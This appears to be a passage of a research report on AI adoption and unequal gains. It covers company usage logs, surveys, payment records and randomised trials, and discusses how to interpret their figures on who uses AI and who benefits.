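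English was heavily over-represented in the free chatbot's conversations from Asian and African countries, and speakers of languages the models handled badly were especially likely to be missing. People who spoke only one of those languages had access to the same product as English speakers but got worse answers, so part of the apparent difference in use was a difference in quality. Models have improved since 2024, and the study can't show how much of this gap remains.

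### Are long-standing users better at it?

The same March report from Anthropic also uses conversations from one week of February 2026 to compare how often long-standing and newer users succeed, as judged by Claude. Long-standing users are again those who had signed up at least six months earlier.

The long-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. They also asked for different things, such as help with AI research and revising manuscripts, while newer users asked for haikus, sports scores and food for parties. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, the gap fell to about 3 points. When it also accounted for the model, the country, the type of use and other differences, the gap was about 4 points.

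Practice could explain this, since people may learn how much context to give, which tasks the model does badly, and when to start again instead of continuing to correct it. But the result could also arise because less successful users quit. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 70% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, so that newcomers average 65%. If everyone in the less successful half quits within six months, the remaining users will average 70%, which is 5 points higher even though nobody has learned anything.

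Anthropic acknowledges this problem, which it calls survivorship bias. Comparing users on the same task doesn't remove it if the people who stayed were always better at explaining themselves. Access may matter too, since long-standing users may be more likely to pay, and paying users can choose any of Claude's models. Controlling for the model removes the effect of using a better one, but not the effect of higher usage limits, which let people keep trying until the answer is right.

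However, controlling for which model people use may hide some differences in skill, because knowing when to use a stronger model may be part of using AI well. Anthropic found that paying users chose Opus, then its strongest class of model, for 55% of coding work and 45% of educational work.

To tell whether experienced users do better because they have learned or because less successful users have quit, Anthropic would have to follow everyone who signed up in a given month, including those who later left, and compare them each month with new users doing the same tasks. New models would help both groups, so any growing advantage among those who stayed would probably come from practice, provided they weren't already doing better in their first week than those who left. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users become more active over time and use it for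 more kinds of task. Learning could explain this, but so could improvements to the product over the same period.

Even if practice explained the whole gap, the gap would be modest, since someone who succeeds 70% of the time instead of 66% finishes about 6% more tasks in the same number of attempts. The effect on leverage could be larger if the extra successes are on long jobs, or if experienced users also need less time per task. Anthropic published no breakdown by task length.

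### When the judge is a model

Claude's judgement of whether a conversation succeeded can differ from the customer's. Random mistakes in these judgements make the gap between two groups look smaller. If Claude wrongly marks 10% of successes as failures and 10% of failures as successes, a true gap of 5 points will appear as a gap of 4. Mistakes that depend on the user are more worrying because they could create a gap where none exists. For example, Claude may rate a conversation as successful because the user writes clear, well-organised requests, even when the answers are wrong.

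People find these judgements difficult too. Daepp and Slaughter had two people label the purpose of the same conversations, which should be easier than judging success, and the two labellers agreed only 69.8% of the time. Their model agreed with the first labeller slightly more often than the second labeller did.

Outside researchers have begun to check some of this work. In a pilot, Anthropic (2026) let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR run their own studies on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic could review the results for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and anything that would help people misuse Claude, but it could not decide the findings. This partly answers the objection that companies publish only the studies that make their products look good.

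Giving outside researchers access does less to solve the problem of relying on an AI to classify conversations, because they also had to use Claude and could not read any conversations themselves. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories without anyone noticing. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI, but some that worked well there failed on Claude conversations, which are less casual. METR's early results were more encouraging, because Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take correlated with the times developers had needed in an earlier study.

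### Expertise with coding agents

Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code provides the strongest evidence in these logs that people with the same tool get different results. It covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The researchers compared sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work, the same subject and a similar estimated value. They compared people with software jobs separately from people without them.

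| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

When a session ran into trouble, such as a failed test, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Experts recovered better even though their troubled sessions involved harder problems. The estimated value of the work in those sessions was about twice as high for experts as for novices.

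Measuring verified success could exaggerate the gap between expertise levels, because Claude rates expertise partly by what the user asks it to verify. Users who ask for tests are therefore more likely both to be rated as experts and to leave proof of success. Partial success depends less on such proof, yet novices still failed completely in 23% of sessions, compared with 8–9% for other users. This suggests the gap probably isn't just an artefact of the evidence required, although Claude still rates both the user and the result.

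Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate. One likely reason is that Claude supplies much of the expertise. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Dana can let Claude choose the programming language and file layout for a reconciliation script. But if she doesn't know that a payment can clear in a different month from its invoice, she won't ask the script to handle it, and she won't notice when the totals are wrong. Someone who knows basic bookkeeping would avoid both mistakes, and thirty more years of experience wouldn't help much with this script.

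The way Anthropic measured success may also understate the benefit of mastery. The partial success rate can't rise far above 92%, and comparing tasks of similar value leaves out what experts gain by taking on more valuable ones. The study also didn't measure how much of the user's time each session took, and an expert who checks work faster can direct more agents even if her sessions succeed no more often.

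If basic competence is enough, skill with agents will probably not concentrate power by itself, because millions of people have basic competence at something. A large group would do well and a smaller one badly, as in the example of the country where half the workers could direct agents. That would be unequal, but no individual would hold much of the total.

Job titles mattered less than expertise. People in software jobs reached verified success in 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for everyone else. In sessions that produced code, 89% of software workers' sessions and 88% of others' were at least partly successful. The verified success rates of the ten largest occupational groups in these coding sessions were all within seven percentage points of the software group's, and managers did slightly better than the software group. The gap between software workers and others didn't change over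 the seven months.

This suggests that a person no longer needs to be a programmer to get a working program. But lawyers who use Claude Code are probably more interested in technology than their colleagues, and many who found it confusing stopped using it before they had logged many sessions. If every lawyer had to use it, the gap between them and the software engineers would probably be larger. Claude also had to guess people's occupations from their files and vocabulary, and it could do so in only about 70% of sessions.

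The log would also count an excellent scheduling app as a success even if nobody ever opened it.

### Do better users delegate more?

In a typical Claude Code session, each message from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a novice. Much of this difference comes from the kind of work experts do and the circumstances in which they do it. When Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions and 60% more output, compared with raw gaps of 140% and more than 400%.

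The March report seems to show the opposite for chat. Long-standing users were much less likely than newer ones to give Claude a whole task with little back-and-forth, and more likely to work with it over several messages. This went against Anthropic's suggestion a year earlier that experienced users would delegate more.

Part of the explanation is that close collaboration and output per message are different measures, and a person can do well on both. For example, someone might send four precise messages, each of which sets off 12 actions, and correct the agent three times along the way. The outside researchers from Stanford found that friction of this kind often helped, because people saw what Claude had misunderstood and made their request clearer. Harder work may also need more discussion. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic reported that conversations about the tasks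 of higher-paid occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those about lower-paid occupations, and that Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn.

People also left more decisions to Claude when they used Claude Code than when they used chat or Cowork, another Anthropic product, to make the same kind of thing. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single message from the user. About two thirds of the overall difference in autonomy between the products came from people handing over more of the same task, and a gap remained when the researchers compared only conversations with the same class of model.

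Another possibility is that experienced users delegate as much as ever, but in a different tool. Suppose Dana has 100 chats a week, in which she delegates 60 tasks and talks through 40. She then learns to use Claude Code and moves 50 of the delegated tasks there. Her chat log now contains 10 delegated tasks and 40 discussions, so the share she delegates appears to have fallen from 60% to 20%, although she delegates as much as before. Coding tasks did move from chat to Anthropic's developer platform and Claude Code during this period, so this has probably happened to some extent.

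A high number of actions per message doesn't always come from expertise. In the Claude Code study, sessions in which Claude made most of the decisions about what to do had the most actions per message, about 16. Some of those users may have known that the job was safe to hand over, while others may not have known what they wanted.

To find out whether people delegate more as they gain experience, a company would need to follow the same accounts across its chat and agent products, and check both how much work people hand over and the results. Anthropic has already linked accounts this way for about 9,700 people who answered its user survey.

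## Surveys and payment records: who uses AI, how deeply, and who pays

Company logs leave out everyone who doesn't use AI and contain little about the lives of those who do. Surveys cover both groups and can record age, income and job. But respondents report their own habits, and most pollsters ask little more than whether and how often people use AI. Surveys are therefore much better evidence about who uses AI than about who uses it well.

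### How many people use AI

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026, in which 49% said they "ever use" a chatbot such as ChatGPT and 24% said they use one about once a day or more. In 2024 Pew found 33%, but it had asked whether people had "ever used" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have said yes in 2024 and would probably say no now, so regular use has probably grown by more than 16 points. Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, writes that half of American adults have never used a chatbot, but the new figure doesn't show this, because some of those who don't use one now may have used one and stopped.

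The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their jobs. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives the figures for 2025, and Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* gives those for early 2026, from a survey of 23,717 people. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) gives the latest figures.

| Share of US employees who use AI at work | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
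|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 40% | 45% | 50% | 52% |
| A few times a week or more | 19% | 23% | 28% | 30% |
| Daily | 8% | 10% | 13% | 15% |

The share of occasional users (the first row minus the second) stayed at 21 or 22% throughout, so nearly all of the growth in the total came from more people using AI at least a few times a week. Frequent users rose from 48% of all users in the second quarter of 2025 to 58% a year later.

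Surveys disagree more about how many people use AI frequently than about how many use it at all. The research organisation Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos interviewed 2,021 adults in early March, and 50% had used an AI service in the past week (Ipsos, *Half of Americans report using AI services*, 2026), close to Pew's 49%. But only 8% used AI on at least six days a week, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, whereas Pew had found 24% using chatbots daily only weeks before. Many people probably use chatbots mainly at work. They might choose "about once a day" from Pew's list of answers but use AI only five days a week, which is below Epoch AI's threshold of six.

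By August, the share who used AI on at least six days had risen to 19%. Thresholds can exaggerate changes like this one, because a person who goes from five days a week to six crosses the threshold with only 20% more use. Still, the rise counts against the view in *No, everyone is not using AI for everything* (yegg, 2026) that use had barely changed in the previous six months to a year.

That essay also describes a measure that doesn't depend on memory. Microsoft estimates from its own usage data that over 30% of working-age Americans use AI, counting only those who spend at least 90 minutes a month on it. The figures for early 2026 therefore vary a great deal with the definition:

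| Who counts as a user | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who used an AI service in the past week | 50% | Ipsos |
| Adults who "ever use" a chatbot | 49% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Working-age people who use AI for at least 90 minutes a month | over 30% | yegg |
| Adults who use a chatbot about once a day or more | 24% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Adults who use AI on at least six days a week | 8% | Edelman |

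### Who pays

Two American banks have counted AI subscriptions in their customers' payments. Illingworth reports that PNC found about 2% of households pay for a generative AI subscription, a share that rose roughly 155% in a year. In March 2026, Bank of America found that about 3% of its customers paid for an AI subscription. By comparison, PNC found that 5% of households spend money on sports betting and about 25% pay for streaming.

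These figures are probably too low. The banks' customers may make some purchases with another bank's card, which would not appear in these figures. A bank may also fail to recognise a subscription bought through a phone's app store. Illingworth points out that household data also leave out the subscriptions companies buy in bulk for their staff.

Even so, most frequent users don't seem to have their own paid plan. About a quarter of adults use a chatbot daily, so probably at least a quarter of households include a daily user. If 3% of households pay, at most about one in eight households with a daily user has a subscription. Paid plans come with higher limits and often better models, so the rest have less access and perhaps also less skill.

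The card data also show that the power users in OpenAI's sevenfold gap are a small group. They are the top 5% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers. If 3% of American households have one subscriber each, power users live in at most about one household in 700.

Most of PNC's paying customers spend $20 a month, and the average subscription lasts seven months. If that average includes subscriptions still running, it understates how long people stay, because the number of paying customers more than doubled in a year and many joined recently. But if people leave after seven months, the group with the best access changes quickly, and a lead that depends on having a paid plan may not last.

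### Which gaps are closing

If AI follows the path of the internet, gaps in whether people use it should close before gaps in how much they use it. We can compare the two gaps using figures from Pew Research Center. The daily figures by age come from its *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily*, and the last column is the second divided by the first.

| US adults, February 2026 | Ever use a chatbot | Use one daily | Daily users as a share of users |
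|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 27% | 54% |
| Women | 47% | 20% | 43% |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 47% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 56% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 45% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 30% |

The gap between men and women fits the prediction best. In 2024 men were 11 points more likely than women to have used a chatbot, and the gap is now three points, which is small enough to be chance. The seven-point gap in daily use is too large to be chance, but it may be closing more slowly because frequent use is at the stage that any use had reached two years ago. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025), from another polling organisation, found that women's daily use rose in 2025.

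Anthropic found a similar gap among people who already use Claude, in the survey that it linked to about 9,700 people's usage. Compared with men in similar occupations, women used Claude Code in a smaller share of their sessions (6.3 percentage points lower) and handed over whole tasks in a smaller share (7.3 points lower). They went back and forth with Claude more. Women made up only 12% of the sample, so those surveyed may not be typical, and it isn't obvious that they get worse results, because close collaboration often helps.

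Age gaps are only partly closing. People in their thirties and forties have caught up with younger adults and are at least as likely to use chatbots every day. People over 65 are about a third as likely as the youngest adults to use a chatbot at all and less than a quarter as likely to use one daily.

Income still makes a large difference. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of people with upper incomes (above about $155,600 for a household of three) use chatbots, compared with 41% of those with lower incomes (below about $51,900). Digital Applied (2026) cites a 2025 Brookings analysis in which 57% of all adults, and 67% of those with a bachelor's degree, had used generative AI for personal purposes. Somewhat over a third of American adults have a bachelor's degree, so about half of the rest must have used generative AI this way.

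NORC found the fastest growth between April and August 2025 among people with lower incomes, and the biggest gains among people with less education. But fast percentage growth from a low base can still leave a group further behind, as it did with agent use at OpenAI. NORC's polls are also small. The November 2025 poll had 1,090 respondents, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), so its estimates for any one income or education group are imprecise.

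Some people who don't use chatbots lack the skill. When Pew asked nonusers about five possible reasons, 29% of them, or about 15% of all adults, said not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason. More people cited lack of interest (60%), concerns about their personal information (54%), and lack of trust in the answers (45%). About two thirds of nonusers said they were unlikely to start within a year.

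Pew's list of reasons for not using chatbots didn't include cost or a poor internet connection, so it can't show whether skill matters more than access. The reasons also overlap. Someone who doesn't know that a chatbot can explain a letter from the tax office will probably say he isn't interested in chatbots. A fairer test would be to ask non-users again after an hour of instruction.

The closest Pew comes to measuring chatbot users' skill is asking how confident they are. Among all adults, 22% of men and 15% of women said they were very or extremely confident in using chatbots, which is about 44% of male users and 32% of female users. But a person who has never noticed a chatbot's mistakes may be more confident than one who checks its work.

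### Differences between people who do the same work

Age, education, race and sex explain surprisingly little about who uses AI for a given task at work. The best evidence comes from Bick, Blandin and colleagues' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). They surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Nobody can answer questions about thousands of tasks, so they identified each worker's occupation and looked up its ten most important tasks in a government database. Workers then marked the tasks they do, 4.7 on average, and those for which they regularly use generative AI.

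By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues call this adoption "widespread but shallow". It is widespread because in four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI. By "shallow" they mean that in most occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers use it, not that individuals use it superficially. Adoption exceeds 70% in only about one in six occupations. Among tasks, it is highest for reading documents to gather technical information, where 61% of the workers who do the task use AI.

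Bick and colleagues tried to predict whether a given worker uses AI for a given task. The task accounts for 11% of the variation. Adding the worker's education, race, sex and age raises this only to 13%. Adding the worker's identity, which reflects their general tendency to use AI across tasks, raises it to 44%.

This large difference between individuals could come from their skill with AI or enthusiasm for it, or from their employers. If Ruth's firm forbids AI because its clients' accounts are confidential, while Dana works for herself, Ruth will answer no for every task and Dana yes for most of them. The difference will look personal even though it comes from access. Some respondents may also tick every box without much thought, which would look like a personal difference too. Bick and colleagues mention the work environment as a possible cause, but their data can't separate it from skill.

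Their comparison of occupations gives another reason to think that workplaces affect who uses AI. They used published ratings of how much AI could help with each occupation's tasks to predict how many of its workers would use it. Clerical workers use it far less than predicted. For example, 8% of receptionists use it, against a predicted 54%, and 17% of medical secretaries, against 61%. Chief executives use it more than predicted (80% against 52%). Bick and colleagues suggest that people with more autonomy can adopt AI more easily, while clerical workers may have weaker technical skills or have to follow rules about confidential data.

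If that is right, the people who already make decisions for others are also the freest to use AI. OpenAI found that early-career employees sent more messages than executives, but its logs cover only companies that had bought ChatGPT, so they leave out workers, such as receptionists, whose employers hadn't. AI use may still be more common among executives, even if those who use it do so less often. The survey's chief executives probably also include many owners of small firms, who have little power over anyone outside their firms.

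### Does using AI teach people to use it more?

Bick and colleagues also looked for evidence that people learn from using AI, so that experience with one task leads them to try it on another. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. This difference is small, as is the gap in success between long-standing and newer users of Claude. Early adopters may also have used AI for more tasks because they were keener from the start.

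A second test tried to remove the effect of this keenness. For each worker, the researchers calculated how often other people use AI for that worker's other tasks. Suppose two office workers both write letters, but one also analyses data, for which many people use AI, while the other greets visitors. If experience carries over, the first should be more likely to use AI for letters too. The results fit this prediction. When the job's mix of tasks raised AI use on a worker's other tasks by 10 percentage points, use on the task in question rose by 5 to 7 points. In a third test, people whose work involved more tasks that suit AI were also more likely to use it at home.

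These results fit the theory that practice leads to more use. But the tests are valid only if people who are keen on AI don't choose jobs with more of the tasks that suit it. Bick and colleagues could compare workers only within broad occupational groups, because people in the same detailed occupation do nearly the same tasks. Within a broad group, someone who enjoys computers may well have chosen a job with more data analysis. Using AI for more tasks also doesn't necessarily mean using it well.

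### Why surveys and chat logs disagree

AI companies also publish figures on the tasks people use AI for, but these figures look very different from the survey's. Bick and colleagues compared each task's share of AI use in their survey with its share in published data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The correlations were 0.11, 0.34 and 0.10 respectively, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The companies' figures also correlated weakly with each other (0.08 to 0.38).

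Part of the difference is that the two methods count different things. The number of chats about a task is:

chats = people who do the task × share who use AI for it × chats each of them needs

Suppose 1,000 people write research reports, and 60% of them use AI for this, with two chats each per week. That makes 1,200 chats a week. If 5,000 people schedule appointments, and 10% of them use AI for this, with three chats each per week, that makes 1,500. A log would contain more chats about scheduling, although report writers are six times as likely to use AI for their task.

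The companies also have to guess what a chat is for, usually without knowing the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks for help with data for a paper, the right category is research, but a model that sees only the chat may classify it as data analysis. OpenAI classified more than 15% of chats as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers have occupations whose official list of tasks includes it. Most people edit as part of a larger task, such as writing a legal brief. Anthropic's comparisons between occupations, such as pharmacists and statistical assistants, have the same weakness because Anthropic assigned conversations to occupations by task.

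But some of the disagreement may come from how the survey counts AI use. The ten most common tasks make up 22% of AI use in the survey and 46–61% in the logs. Bick and colleagues count each task once for each worker who uses AI for it, whether she does so for five minutes a week or all day. If people spend most of their AI time on a few kinds of work, this method would hide it. It would also hide most of the difference between Ruth and Dana, who might tick the same boxes.

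### Who reports benefits

The same survey gives a rough measure of average leverage. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports its May 2026 results, which imply that workers spent 6.3% of all work hours using generative AI and saved time equal to 2.2% of work hours. That is about 21 minutes saved per hour of use, so in an hour with AI the average user does work that would otherwise have taken about an hour and 21 minutes, a leverage of about 1.35.

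Dana's leverage of ten is far above this. If nobody lost time by using AI, at most about 4% of the hours people spend with it could have a leverage of ten, because those hours alone would account for the entire saving. But people are bad at estimating the time they save, and a respondent with five agents may not know how to count the hours she spends on them.

Groups that are equally likely to use AI can report different benefits. In Pew's survey, 35% of men but only 25% of women said that chatbots help their productivity. Since men and women are about equally likely to use chatbots, that is roughly 70% of male users and 53% of female users. Part of the gap may arise because more men use chatbots every day, or because men and women use them for different things. Men may also rate themselves more generously, as they perhaps do when reporting their confidence.

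The American Job Quality Study examined how the benefits of AI vary by type of job. Gallup, one of the organisations behind it, reports that the second edition covers more than 17,000 workers, of whom 41% have "quality jobs", meaning jobs with fair pay and benefits, a safe and respectful workplace, chances to grow, sustainable schedules and a voice in decisions. At least weekly, 28% of employees use AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). AI users say they work faster and more creatively, but they are more likely to have had quality jobs already (Jones, 2026, *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*).

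Benefits can be uneven in this way even if AI helps every user equally. Suppose 36% of people with quality jobs and 22% of other workers use AI weekly, which would give the overall rate of 28% that the study found. If each user gains the same amount, people with quality jobs, who are 41% of workers, get 53% of the gains. Training the other workers would help only if they lack skill with AI. If they work in warehouses and kitchens, they may have little to use AI for.

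The link between AI use and having a voice in workplace decisions is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring power. But it doesn't show that AI gave anyone that voice, since employers who listen to their staff may also be more willing to buy them software.

In Anthropic's survey, 86% of respondents reported gains in speed, 82% in the scope of their work and 69% in its quality. In Pew's survey, only 61% of chatbot users said that chatbots help their productivity, and most of those said "a little". Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions in the weeks it studied. About 30% of its respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

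Anthropic's linked data also connects people's survey answers to how they use Claude. People who delegated more whole tasks were more optimistic about their future pay and their chances of finding a new job. They were also more likely to say AI had made their skills more valuable, but no more likely to say they were learning more. This may be because enthusiasts both delegate more and expect more. Anthropic found nearly the same pattern after accounting for how long people had used Claude, but this is a weak check because some enthusiasts are new users. The answers also don't show whether anyone's pay rose.

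Other Gallup results suggest that most gains are modest. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort. Gallup found that productivity gains are most common among leaders and knowledge workers, and that few employees think AI has fundamentally changed how their organisation works.

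### Few surveys cover agents

Almost all of these questions are about chatbots or AI in general. Bick and colleagues define generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and give ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Dana might not think this includes an agent that reconciles accounts overnight. When Pew asked what kind of AI comes to mind first, fewer than 0.5% of people named agents. In a 2025 Gallup survey reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), about six in ten employees who use AI relied on chatbots or virtual assistants.

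The closest exception is an Epoch AI poll from July 2026, which asked workers which AI services they pay for, how much they edit AI's output, and which tasks they delegate to AI instead of to other people (Ipsos, 2026). These questions come much closer to measuring effective use than a question about frequency does. The answers about editing are still ambiguous, since a worker may edit little because she gave good instructions or because she didn't read the result.

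An ordinary national survey would include too few agent users to give precise estimates about them, even if it added a question about agents. Under 1% of people with personal ChatGPT accounts used Codex in the four weeks that OpenAI studied. If other chatbot users are similar, the 2,605 chatbot users in Pew's survey would include at most about 26 people who direct a coding agent, and estimates about that group would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Pollsters would have to recruit extra agent users, as Pew already does with Asian Americans.

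Researchers would also have to interview the same people repeatedly. Gallup's published totals show that 13% of employees used AI daily in early 2026 and 15% did a few months later, but the totals would be the same if nearly everyone in the first group had stopped and others had replaced them. A good survey would therefore follow a few thousand people for several years, record which AI plan each person has, and give everyone the same task to complete with an agent each year. Researchers could then see whether those who did best in the first year were still ahead in the third, and whether their incomes had grown faster than those of people in similar jobs.

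## Experiments with one person and one AI: who gains when access is equal

Suppose a company's logs show that Dana's sessions with an AI agent succeed more often than Ruth's. The difference may have little to do with AI, because Dana might be the better bookkeeper even without it. The logs can't show how either would have done without AI.

In a randomised trial, researchers give everyone the same task and decide by lottery who gets an AI system. Suppose that people like Dana average 80 without AI and 90 with it, while people like Ruth average 50 without it and 80 with it. AI has cut the gap from 30 points to 10. A log would contain only the scores with AI, so a reader might think that AI had created the 10-point gap. The lottery also prevents keen people from choosing a better plan than everyone else.

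Trials equalise access, but people still decide how much to use the AI they are given. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a trial of two AI systems that write doctors' notes. Doctors used them in only about a third of visits, and roughly 15% never used theirs. Trials are also usually short, and the researchers choose the task. Such trials can't show which jobs someone would hand over to AI if free to choose, or whether that person would take clients from others.

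### When weaker performers gain more

The best-known study of who gains from AI at work is by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. A company gave its customer-support workers an assistant that suggested replies and was trained on past conversations, including those of the best workers. The company introduced the assistant in stages, as Norway did with broadband, rather than assigning it by lottery. Leigh reports that workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less experienced and less skilled workers solved around 30% more. Workers two months into the job did about as well with the assistant as those with more than six months' experience did without it. The most experienced workers gained less, and the quality of their work sometimes fell.

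Other early studies found the same pattern. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results below.

| Participants | AI system | Average effect | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,172 customer-support workers | Assistant built on GPT-3, 2020–21 | 15% more problems solved per hour | Novices and less skilled workers |
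| 444 professionals doing writing tasks | ChatGPT, early 2023 | Faster and better writing | Weaker writers |
| 758 management consultants | GPT-4, 2023 | 12% more tasks, done 25% faster | Weaker consultants (43%, against 17% for the top half) |
| 4,867 software developers | Coding assistant, 2022–23 | 26% more tasks | Less experienced developers |

The simplest explanation is that the AI supplied something the better workers already had. A suggested reply helps a novice who doesn't know what to write, but a veteran who already knows just has more to read. A trial at the online retailer Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), fits this explanation. The weakest customer-service workers improved most with an AI assistant, while the top performers' quality declined. With the assistant, the top performers took longer to reply, and more of their customers got in touch again straight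 away.

A narrower gap doesn't prove that weaker workers used AI well. If everyone pasted in the same AI answer, everyone would get the same score. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) call this "passive pasting" and suspect that it explains some of the gains among novices. They also found that over 70% of experiments use simple, well-defined tasks, where pasting works best. On complex tasks, the evidence is mixed on whether weaker or stronger workers gain more.

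Cruces and colleagues tried to find out how much of the gain from using AI comes from pasting its output. Between September and November 2025, they recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45, half of them with much more education than the other half. Each participant read an email from a fictional boss, worked through several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. The researchers randomly chose who could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which was released that April. The best performers earned about $18, more than 15 hours' pay at the local minimum wage, which gave participants good reason to try.

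Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person in the more educated group beat about 71% of the less educated group. With AI, the less educated group gained 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group gained 0.83, which narrowed the gap to 0.14, about a quarter of its original size.

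Scores still varied among people with AI, so they didn't all submit the same good answer. In the chat logs, less educated participants got a lot of help from the assistant, while more educated ones used it somewhat better, for instance by writing more detailed requests. Part of the remaining gap could therefore come from differences in how effectively people used the AI.

Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. People who had used the assistant did no worse than those who hadn't, and among the less educated, those who had used it did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations). These less educated users still trailed the more educated users by 0.20. People who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task whether or not they put in much effort, but only those who also worked hard did much better in the follow-up. This last comparison is weaker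 evidence because participants chose how hard to work.

### When stronger performers gain more

Running a business is a much less well-defined task than answering an email. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. Some of them got a business adviser built on GPT-4, a model from 2023, which they could ask anything over WhatsApp.

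The published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear effect on average revenue or profit. But entrepreneurs who were already doing well may have gained more than 15%, while those who were doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed. According to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), the stronger entrepreneurs were more likely to act on advice specific to their business, and the weaker ones on generic recommendations.

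Suppose Ruth asks how to get more clients. The AI suggests cutting her fees, advertising, and offering to fix the late tax returns of the restaurants on her street. She has to know her trade to see that the third idea is better than the first. If she cuts her fees and gets no new clients, she is worse off than if she had never asked. An entrepreneur may lose months of profit by accepting a bad suggestion, while a customer-support worker spoils one conversation.

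Alex Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, argues that AI narrows gaps when people have a well-defined task the AI can do and actually use the tool. Kenya's entrepreneurs had no such task. Findings from other open-ended settings are consistent with this. Cruces and colleagues mention a university debating competition in which AI helped stronger debaters more. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in which beginner programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced programmers for 27%, yet only the experienced programmers became more productive, the reverse of what the trials with developers found. The study wasn't a trial, so beginners who use a lot of AI may differ from other beginners. But it also covers work that people chose themselves, and experience may help them choose well.

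### Trials with agents

Almost all of these people used AI that gives suggestions. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviews the productivity studies and finds that all of them tested chat or code-completion tools. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that few studies cover one person directing a team of agents, as Dana does.

METR's two trials with software developers show why this gap is hard to fill. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, and tasks with AI took 19% longer. Lobentanzer points out that the developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterward still thought it had made them 20% faster. Self-reported time savings in surveys could be just as wrong.

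METR (2026) recruited 57 developers for the second trial, which started in August 2025. They increasingly used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The ten who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that there may have been no speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyses the data and finds a speedup of 6% across the whole sample. The ten returning developers had better tools and more practice than before, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

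METR considers these figures very weak evidence because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Many developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. For example, AI might save a developer 10% of the time on six one-hour tasks and 80% on four others, or 38% overall. If she submitted only the first six, the trial would measure a 10% saving.

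Some developers who ran several agents also found it hard to report their time, because they worked on something else while an agent was busy. METR plans to try shorter, more intensive experiments, better pay and fixed tasks.

Researchers who only want to know who gets more from agents could avoid most of these difficulties by giving everyone the same agents and the same tasks. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the trial would show how much people's results differ, though not how much AI adds. The researchers would then have to find out whether the best performers were good at directing agents or good at the subject.

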